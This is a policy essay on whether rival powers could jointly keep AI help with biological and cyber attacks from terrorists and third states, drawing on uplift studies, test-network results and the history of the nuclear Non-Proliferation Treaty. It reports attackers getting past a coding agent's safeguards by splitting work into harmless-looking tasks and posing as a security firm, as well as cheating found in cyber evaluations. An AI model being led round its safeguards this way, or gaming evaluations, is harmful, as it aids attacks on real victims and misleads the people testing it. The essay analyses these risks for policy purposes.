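# Great-power cooperation to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and third states

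## Why rivals might deny dangerous AI to others together

In joint denial, two or more rival powers act together to keep a dangerous capability from everyone else, while each of them may keep it. In the best-known case, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on a treaty to stop other states from building nuclear weapons, even though they were deep in an arms race with each other. The question now is whether rivals should do the same with artificial intelligence (AI), especially with the help it can give with biological and cyber attacks. Specialists call that help *uplift*, meaning the increase in an actor's ability to do harm that comes from using AI.

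Governments that mean to go on competing ought to find it easier to jointly deny dangerous AI to outsiders than to agree to arms control, which would require them to limit themselves. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* opened an exchange of essays among American and Chinese members of a Track II dialogue, in which experts talk without officially representing their governments. One Chinese respondent, Zheng Lefeng, wrote that the aim was for the two countries to leave each other's AI development alone and restrict non-state actors' access to the most destabilizing capabilities. Official diplomacy is well short of that aim. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue and on a channel for warnings about AI incidents, but Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that neither comes with any means of enforcement or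 verification.

### The parties

The United States and China matter most because they are the main suppliers. Chan observes that American and Chinese laboratories develop and run the vast majority of the top models, and the most powerful computing clusters are in the same two countries. A draft treaty with a much larger aim, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), starts from the same fact and would make both countries the first members of its governing council.

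Russia is well behind the United States and China in AI, but it is a nuclear superpower and a major cyber power, with long experience working with Washington on nonproliferation. In *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, Petrovics (2026) argues that superpower cooperation historically sustained the nuclear nonproliferation regime and that superpower rivalry now erodes it.

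Outsiders are third states and non-state actors. Third states are all states other than the great powers that are cooperating. Non-state actors are people or groups not acting for a government, such as a terrorist cell or a criminal gang. The two are hard to separate in practice, because governments arm proxies and tolerate gangs, and models, cloud services and skilled people constantly cross borders.

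### How an outsider gains the capability

The cheapest way to gain access is to open an account for a hosted model, one that runs on its developer's computers. Chan puts the price of access to a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, at several hundred dollars. The developer keeps some control because it can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. But an attacker whose request is refused can try another company. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage", which means choosing the least restricted system available, whichever country it comes from.

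The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control. Anyone can download the model's trained parameters (its weights), run the model on private hardware and modify it, including by training away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies.

Outsiders can also steal the weights of a model that its developer meant to keep private. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges corporate security unlikely to hold against well-resourced states, but adds that a state that has stolen secrets can still guard them against further spread. A great power could therefore steal a model without terrorists getting the capability, but they might get it if the thief were a gang or a state that sells what it steals.

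An outsider can also buy computing power as chips or rent it from a data centre, and use it to train a model or adapt an existing one. This is enormously expensive at the frontier, but the price drops quickly below it, and much of the disagreement about AI nonproliferation is over how quickly.

Lastly, a state may help another acquire the technology. Both superpowers shared nuclear technology in the 1950s before they jointly created the international agency that places safeguards on such assistance (Jeffrey Colgan and Nicholas Miller, *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing*, Watson Institute, 2019). The evidence for AI is thinner. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a working exchange of military knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and argues that war zones pass on practice in using weapons under real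 conditions, which no download contains. Its example is drones. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 233 in 2022, and cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. But the attacks increased before those reports, and so far human skill has spread rather than AI knowledge.

### Why one power's restraint achieves little

An attacker needs only one supplier. If American companies restrict access to their models and Chinese companies release equivalent ones, or the other way round, the attacker uses whichever models remain open, and the power that restricted access gets very little in return.

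Some invented numbers show what follows from this. Take two powers, A and B. Each expects harm of 100 from AI-assisted attacks if either of them supplies the capability to outsiders. ("Expected harm" here can have the meaning that Kempkey and colleagues give it for terrorism: the rate of attempts, times the chance of success, times the severity.) If both restrict, expected harm falls to 10, because some attackers still get through. Restricting costs the power that does it 30, in lost sales, slower research and lost influence abroad. The last of these is a real consideration for Beijing, which is courting other countries with open-source AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The total costs are then:

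| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A 40, B 40 | A 130, B 100 |
| A does not restrict | A 100, B 130 | A 100, B 100 |

Both powers do best when both restrict, but restricting alone is the worst outcome for the power that does it, so each should restrict only if it trusts the other to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If A thinks B will restrict with probability *p*, A's expected loss is 40*p* + 130(1 − *p*), or 130 − 90*p*, if it restricts, and 100 if it doesn't, whatever B does. A should therefore restrict when *p* is above one third. If restricting added 60 to A's loss instead of 30, *p* would have to be above two thirds. Evidence that B is restricting is valuable because it raises *p*.

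Suppose instead that attackers seldom target B, so that its expected harm is 20 if either power supplies and 2 if both restrict, with everything else unchanged.

| | B restricts | B does not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | A 40, B 32 | A 130, B 20 |
| A does not restrict | A 100, B 50 | A 100, B 20 |

B now loses 32 if both restrict and 20 if it does nothing. It therefore prefers to do nothing however much it trusts A, so better verification would not change its choice. A can foresee this, so it does not restrict either and loses 100. Joint restriction would reduce A's loss by 60 and add 12 to B's, so a transfer from A to B of between 12 and 60, in money or in concessions on another matter, would leave both better off. A penalty of more than 12 for supplying would also change B's choice, as would a way of restricting that placed a burden of less than 18 on B.

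A government that shelters hackers who attack only foreigners is in B's position. The first step in proposing a remedy is therefore to establish whether two rivals are playing the first game or the second. This is often hard to tell, because a government that cares little about a threat has good reason to talk as if it cared.

The example oversimplifies by assuming that restriction by one power alone has no effect on harm. If A's restriction removed more than 30 of the 100, A would gain by acting alone. That could happen for as long as A's models were far ahead of B's.

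Third states need incentives too, and the theory of these is more developed in the nuclear literature. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats proliferation as many prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals, each of which would arm for fear that its neighbour will, and asks what mix of threats and bribes the superpowers should use to hold them back. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that widespread nonproliferation is possible only if the superpowers collude to coerce some states, and that they can do so only if most states comply willingly. Such threats and bribes don't work on terrorist cells, so the powers have to restrict what non-state actors can obtain.

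### The proposal in "Superintelligence Strategy"

The fullest plan for keeping dangerous AI from others is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Its nonproliferation part has three elements, which Toner summarizes and then criticizes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Compute security means tracking advanced chips to restrict their spread. Information security means securing the weights of models that people could misuse. AI security means technical safeguards that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

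Each of these roughly matches a way an outsider gains capability. Compute security deals with bought and rented computing power, and AI security deals with hosted models. Information security deals with theft, and also with open weights if governments apply it to releases. None of the three covers deliberate help from a state, and preventing that depends on governments restraining themselves.

The plan addresses relations between the great powers separately, through a deterrence scheme called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The two parts of the plan are hard to reconcile. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that a regime based on the threat of sabotage needs security strong enough to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, yet weak enough for rival states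 to see one another's progress and disrupt it. A power that helps a rival keep terrorists out may therefore make it harder for its own spies to get in. It is unclear whether a level of security that meets both needs exists, or whether a laboratory could aim for it.

Toner raises a different objection, which applies to joint denial however well the great powers get on. She separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Training the best model of the day costs more every year, so a policy aimed at the frontier involves monitoring only a few large projects. Preventing terrorism means targeting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox. Once one model has that capability, the cost of building another that has it falls steeply. Toner writes that a capability that first requires a world-class cluster often requires only a high-end gaming chip a couple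 of years later. She asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. Denial would become more invasive and less effective at the same time.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, go further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that open-weight models and paid access together give the public AI that is at most a few months behind the frontier. They would focus instead on resilience, by patching software in hospitals and power grids, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and tracking dangerous materials.

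If either objection is right, the expected harm of 10 in the example above rises as other suppliers catch up, even if A and B both keep restricting. Once it passes 70, restricting leaves them worse off than not restricting. This is a reason to treat joint denial as a delay, but a weaker reason to forgo the delay altogether. Toner herself favours limited efforts to lengthen what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a frontier model first shows a dangerous capability and when everyone has it. The value of that time depends on what defenders can do with it. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because they think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, a few months' delay gives less protection against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, where a patch can fix a flaw in days, and it would be worth giving up more to make the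 denial last longer.

### What cooperation can give away

Even where both powers want to restrict dangerous AI, working together has its own dangers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic account of them. It begins with why rivals cooperate on strategic technology at all. One reason is that no country can manage some risks alone, such as cross-border crime. Sometimes the country with the lead simply shares its technology, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent the unauthorized detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States could share the designs because the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons themselves.

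AI safety research can seldom be separated so cleanly, and Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of working on it jointly. Joint work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, since some safety techniques also make models perform better. It may help the rival more than oneself, because a good test for dangerous abilities includes ways of drawing out a model's best performance, which the rival can use on its own systems. It may expose secrets in other fields, for example when estimating the cyber threat to a country's infrastructure requires detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. And it may give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in a jointly built verification tool so that it can later fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues then rate four areas of work against these risks.

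| Area of joint work | Advances capabilities globally | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations of models | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

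The ratings are expert judgements about research, so they leave out operations such as exchanging the names of suspects. They still show a problem for joint denial, because two powers trying to agree on which models are too dangerous to release would naturally compare test results on biology and hacking, and those evaluations reveal the most. Protocols are safer because each side can apply a common rule at home without opening its laboratories to the other. Bucknall and colleagues discuss, as one candidate, a shared technical standard for protecting model weights, which would let both countries improve their defences against theft while keeping their actual security arrangements secret.

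## What AI adds to biological and cyber attacks by small groups

The expected harm of 100 in the earlier example was invented. How much two rivals should give up for joint denial depends on the real expected harm, which nobody can measure directly. Researchers therefore measure uplift by giving one group an AI model and another only the ordinary internet, then comparing what each achieves. For cyberattacks, there is also evidence from real use, because criminals and spies already use AI and the companies that run the models catch some of them.

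On present evidence, AI adds more to cyberattacks than to biological attacks. The best models can take over a hardened test network on their own for a few hundred dollars, and attackers have used weaker models against real victims. On many written biology tests, AI gives novices answers as good as an expert's. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices who used AI were no more likely to finish the work than novices who didn't.

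### Biological knowledge

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, was one of the first controlled studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. In it, 36 people working in small teams planned an attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. But the models dated from 2023 and often refused to help, so the result reflects their safeguards as well as their abilities.

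By early 2025, models had improved enough that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. The questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people new to biology, which a model's own score doesn't measure. The study had two groups of novices. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy and worked through written questions over two months, and 47 had a technical background and mostly did one programming task each. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI also had scores on four of the tests,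 and the novices with AI beat them on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time, so the comparison probably favors the novices.

Nearly 90% of the study's participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses, despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the same models could give more help to people who learned to use them better.

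### From answers to a working agent

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous content switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on a series of tasks that stood in for making a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

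This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with plausible values from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The AI group also got further before failing, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

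The models' knowledge helped so little partly because novices often don't know what to ask and can't tell when an answer is wrong, whereas the experts who write test questions know which details matter. In the trial, models frequently gave wrong details on the task that needed the most design work, and participants with AI requested materials sooner but picked the right ones no more often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone do a delicate job teaches more than reading about it. Only one task had enough successes to compare heavier and lighter AI users, and the heavier users did no better.

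AI therefore seems to help most with finding and explaining procedures, and least with manual skill and noticing that something has gone wrong. Participants in the trial also avoided much of what a terrorist group would face, because Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and did not ask anyone to join the separate tasks into a single project. Governments can still obstruct those steps, whatever happens to the models.

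A smaller pilot points to the same barrier. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave simple laboratory work to Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience, and concluded that the main obstacle is often skill rather than knowledge. Ten participants are far too few to settle how much AI helps.

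Novices may also be the wrong people to test, since someone with training asks better questions and catches more mistakes. Anthropic ran a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise wrote virology protocols. Those with the model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 11.6 for those with only the internet. In a second trial, participants wrote plans for a catastrophic attack. Expert graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out, according to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests. Both trials tested only written work, so they don't show how much AI helps a trained biologist in the lab.

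### What developers have decided

Developers have to choose safeguards before anyone has settled these questions. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

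Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be over the first threshold and under the second, but called this judgement much less clear than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such attackers are more likely to be third states or rich organizations than lone terrorists. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same two ratings, with some uncertainty. It gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1 and kept its existing biological safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for general release.

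OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, "High" for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the outside biosecurity organization SecureBio describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. More worryingly, SecureBio found that an early variant with its outer filters switched off rarely refused a set of dangerous requests that earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was never exposed, but the episode shows how a developer can weaken one layer of protection without meaning to.

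These ratings are precautions. Anthropic can put a model over CB-1 without having seen a novice make anything, and the laboratory trials give some reason to think that the novice would fail. But the trials go out of date quickly, and manual skill may become less of a barrier. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents can already do some biological design work by themselves, which lets experts try far more designs than before. OpenAI tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, as Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. If automated laboratories took over the handling, a novice's lack of manual skill would be much less of an obstacle, and the laboratories' checks on their customers would become more important.

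### Breaking into test networks

A cyber attack has no laboratory stage, so a test can come much closer to a real attack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses simulated networks that a model has to take over without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and the testers had planted a way in. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

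The institute then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time the institute used it. The results below come from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

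| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Several conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security staff were monitoring the network or responding to the attack. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the testers had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. But the models had no login details or internet access, and the institute regards the result as a minimum estimate of what they can do. The test is therefore good evidence that the models can take over a fairly well-built network from a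 foothold, though it gives little indication of whether they could do so unnoticed.

The price matters as much as the success rate. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, a hundred such attacks would cost less than $17,000. Small groups have never had many skilled hackers, but they could now hire the equivalent by the hour if they found a comparable model that would assist with attacks. Safeguards on the strongest models therefore matter a good deal, as does the behaviour of the supplier with the next most capable models.

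Tests on real products show a more uneven advance. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tested whether models could find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither solved any in the top category, "Elite". Progress is still fast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber task models could do reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate the previous November was eight months.

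### Real attacks

Attackers were already using AI when the models were much weaker. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal then threatened to publish the data, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The same report describes someone who charged $400 to $1,200 a copy for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller apparently couldn't have written working malware without AI, so this is a clearer example of uplift than the extortion case, where AI may mostly have helped the criminal work faster.

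States also use AI in cyber attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude Code to attack about thirty organizations worldwide and had broken into a few. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at only a handful of decisions. The attackers got around its safeguards by splitting the operation into harmless-looking tasks and posing as a security firm. The model also made things up, including login details that did not work, which is a handicap when nobody is checking the attack closely.

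That same month, Google's threat researchers reported on malware that Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine. During the attack, the malware sent requests to a language model, which wrote commands for it to run. The model was Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the malware accessed it through Hugging Face, an American model-sharing platform.

Such reports show that AI helps real attackers, but not how often. Each company sees only its own users and decides which cases to publish, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware may never appear in any company's records. In biology, by contrast, the case for uplift rests mainly on tests. A hacker can try a model's suggestion at once and, if it fails, try again with almost nothing lost. Someone making a biological agent may wait days to learn that a step has failed, and each attempt uses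 up materials and risks discovery.

### How large is the threat?

Sceptics can make a respectable case from this evidence. The best biological trial found no significant effect, and much of the documented misuse consists of familiar crimes done faster. Zero Energy had no defenders, and test scores in this field need careful reading. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

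The case is strongest for lone novices in biology. It is weaker for trained people, whom the laboratory trials left out, and for models released after mid-2025. In cyber, speed is a form of uplift, since a gang that can attack ten times as many hospitals does more harm even if each attack is ordinary. The test had no defenders, which is a serious gap, but many real organizations also leave their networks unmonitored at night.

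Kempkey and colleagues take a middle position on terrorism. They judge that AI help with planning will probably increase both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed, but that the physical difficulty of carrying out an attack limits how much worse each one gets. They note that these judgements cover only the direction of change, not its size.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI experts, conducted over three rounds in late 2025. The experts could read each other's anonymous reasoning and revise their answers. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks within five years above 10%, even if companies and governments took practical precautions. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.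 A series of cyberattacks could cause losses that large without killing many people, so the figure is not an estimate of the chance of mass death.

There is also reason to doubt the experts' calibration. Before the results of the laboratory trial came out, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. They overestimated both groups and expected a large effect from AI where the trial found none. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports a forecast more useful for policy, that if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double. Repeating the trial with each generation of models would give two governments a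 shared reason to tighten or relax restrictions. For now, they would have to rely on a result that is more than a year old.

### Are the United States and China equally exposed?

Chan argues that both countries have an interest in preventing AI-enabled attacks on their infrastructure and public safety. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese respondents, agrees and writes that preventing such harm is not a concession to a rival. Neither measures how much AI adds to these attacks, and both had diplomatic reasons to stress shared interests, so any estimate has to rest mostly on reasoning about the kinds of attack.

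An outbreak of a contagious disease in either the United States or China would probably reach the other, so a terrorist who hated only Americans could still kill a great many Chinese people. For contagious biological weapons, the two powers are therefore in something like the first game of the previous section, where each will restrict if it trusts the other to do the same. This reasoning doesn't apply to toxins or to diseases that don't spread between people, because the attacker can choose the victims.

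Hackers can also choose their targets. A gang may attack countries where companies pay the largest ransoms, or avoid the country whose police could arrest it, so one power may suffer far more than the other. This is the second game, in which the less exposed power will not restrict dangerous capabilities without a payment or a penalty. A government that uses AI models against its rival, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China, may also oppose safeguards that hinder its own operations. Under joint denial, it could keep using its own models this way but would have to stop lending them to proxies.

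So the powers' interests are most alike in biology, where the evidence of uplift is thinner, and may well diverge in cyber, where it is strong. Qi adds that many developing countries are more exposed to AI-enabled cybercrime and less able to respond, so some of the harm from leaving models unrestricted falls on countries that neither supplier has to answer to. But even a power that hackers seldom target is at risk from them. For example, Chan describes a non-state group attacking one of the two countries and making the attack look like the other's work.

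## US–Soviet cooperation on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the longest-running case of joint denial. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated most of it between 1965 and 1968, while American forces in Vietnam were fighting an army that Moscow supplied. The treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons (the two superpowers, Britain, France and China) and required every other member not to acquire them.

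In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to build nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified American documents, only five more countries have built them since the treaty was signed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. Israel's programme was far advanced before the treaty existed. Historians disagree about how much US–Soviet cooperation contributed to this restraint.

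### The quarrel over NATO

West Germany was the main obstacle to a treaty. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, many Europeans doubted that the United States would risk its own cities to defend theirs, and Washington feared that some European countries would build their own nuclear weapons. In December 1960, Washington proposed a Multilateral Force, under which it would transfer five submarines with nuclear missiles to NATO while the American president kept sole control over firing. West Germany was the only strong supporter. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, writes that the force seemed to offer West Germany a way to get an independent deterrent. Moscow saw the same possibility, and its objections grew in 1964, when Washington revealed that mixed crews would put German sailors next to the missiles.

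The first American draft treaty, in August 1965, prohibited the transfer of nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a state that had none. This wording left room for a nuclear force owned by an alliance, and Soviet diplomats complained that it would allow a whole fleet. The Soviet draft, a month later, would have barred non-nuclear allies from any part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. It also threatened NATO's existing arrangements, under which allied forces trained to deliver American bombs in a war.

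Each side eventually gave up part of its position. President Johnson abandoned the Multilateral Force, which France was lobbying against and the Pentagon thought redundant, and the Senate was unlikely to allow the transfer of nuclear weapons to it. The Soviet Union stopped insisting that the treaty mention alliances. In autumn 1966 three American and three Soviet diplomats worked through alternative wordings, and the two governments settled on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". The United States held that its bombs in West Germany had not been transferred because they remained in American custody. The Soviet Union refused to be bound by this interpretation but signed the treaty anyway.

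The ambiguity made the treaty possible but led to a dispute later. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons on its own allies' territory and kept its criticism of NATO's arrangements quiet. After withdrawing those weapons, it had less reason to hold back, and Selezneva notes that since 2014 Russia has claimed that the NATO arrangements violate the treaty.

On 24 August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva, which they chaired together. Article III, on inspections, was blank. Euratom, the nuclear organization of several Western European states, ran its own inspections and did not want those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as well. Moscow suspected that relying on Euratom's inspections would let NATO members escape scrutiny. In January 1968 the Soviet Union accepted an American text that let states make their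 inspection agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group.

Both governments were in a hurry by then. The Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov had warned the Americans that the non-nuclear states were ganging up on them both and that only a month or two remained. American officials thought China's nuclear tests and the Six Day War had given Moscow reasons besides its fear of Germany to want a treaty. The United Nations General Assembly commended the text in June 1968 with 95 votes in favour, and more than 50 countries joined the two superpowers and Britain in signing it on 1 July.

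### The bargain

Under Article I, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help a state without them to make or acquire them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear members promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they accept IAEA inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, and every member agrees to export nuclear material and specialized equipment to them only under inspection. In return, Article IV recognizes their right to civilian nuclear energy and promises them access to the technology. Article VI commits all members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

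States without nuclear weapons made definite promises that inspectors could check. The commitments they received in return were much vaguer, above all Article VI, on disarmament, which has no deadline. The superpowers' draft of August 1967 had no disarmament article. In his *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty* (1967), Johnson said the issue was "not whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not", but for many governments it was. In September, Mexico proposed a separate disarmament article. The National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (2018) traces the proposal to a fear of permanent "second class status".

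The complaint that the nuclear powers broke this promise is largely fair for the treaty's first two decades, as their combined arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. The arsenals then shrank by more than four-fifths, though more because the Cold War ended than because of Article VI. Petrovics now sees an arms race approaching among the United States, Russia and China. Resentment of unequal treatment has not driven most members out of the treaty, but it probably makes them less willing to accept stricter inspections.

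Some countries refused to join the treaty from the start. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, told a Canadian envoy that with China and Pakistan as neighbors she had to keep the option of building a bomb, even after he warned that Canada might review its aid. The head of India's atomic energy commission, Vikram Sarabhai, set conditions for supporting the treaty, including a freeze on the superpowers' nuclear forces and stronger protection against nuclear threats, but neither superpower would agree. Pakistan then refused because India had, and Argentina and Chile held back because Brazil did. Israel also stayed out. France and China, which the treaty recognized as nuclear powers, joined only in 1992.

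The treaty's rules for members also had a gap. Article IV allows members to enrich uranium if inspectors can watch, and a member can leave with three months' notice. Before the signing, a State Department analyst warned that a country could reach "nuclear pregnancy" within the rules, withdraw, and build weapons soon afterwards.

### Inspections, pressure and export rules

A state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare the state's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. It should hold 105 kg. If the inspectors find 97 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, which is the amount the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

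The method works less well at large plants. At a plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement error amounts to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. The method also covers only what a state declares. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a treaty member in good standing, had run a large secret nuclear programme. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites in countries that accept the protocol.

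The treaty doesn't require the nuclear powers to accept inspection, so neither superpower had to open its weapons plants to the other. This avoided one of the hardest problems in arms control. If either had armed an ally with nuclear weapons, the evidence would have had to come from intelligence or from inspectors in the ally's territory.

Each superpower also worked to keep its own allies from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union gave its allies no access to its weapons, while the United States had to persuade its allies because they could refuse. It repeatedly reassured West Germany about NATO's defences and sent a special mission to calm Australia. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon work that could have led to a bomb.

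In May 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, using plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The test exposed a weakness in controls on nuclear exports. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London, and in 1978 the group published common export rules. Buyers had to promise not to make nuclear explosives and to accept IAEA safeguards on what they bought, while sellers would show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, included France, an important exporter that had not signed the NPT.

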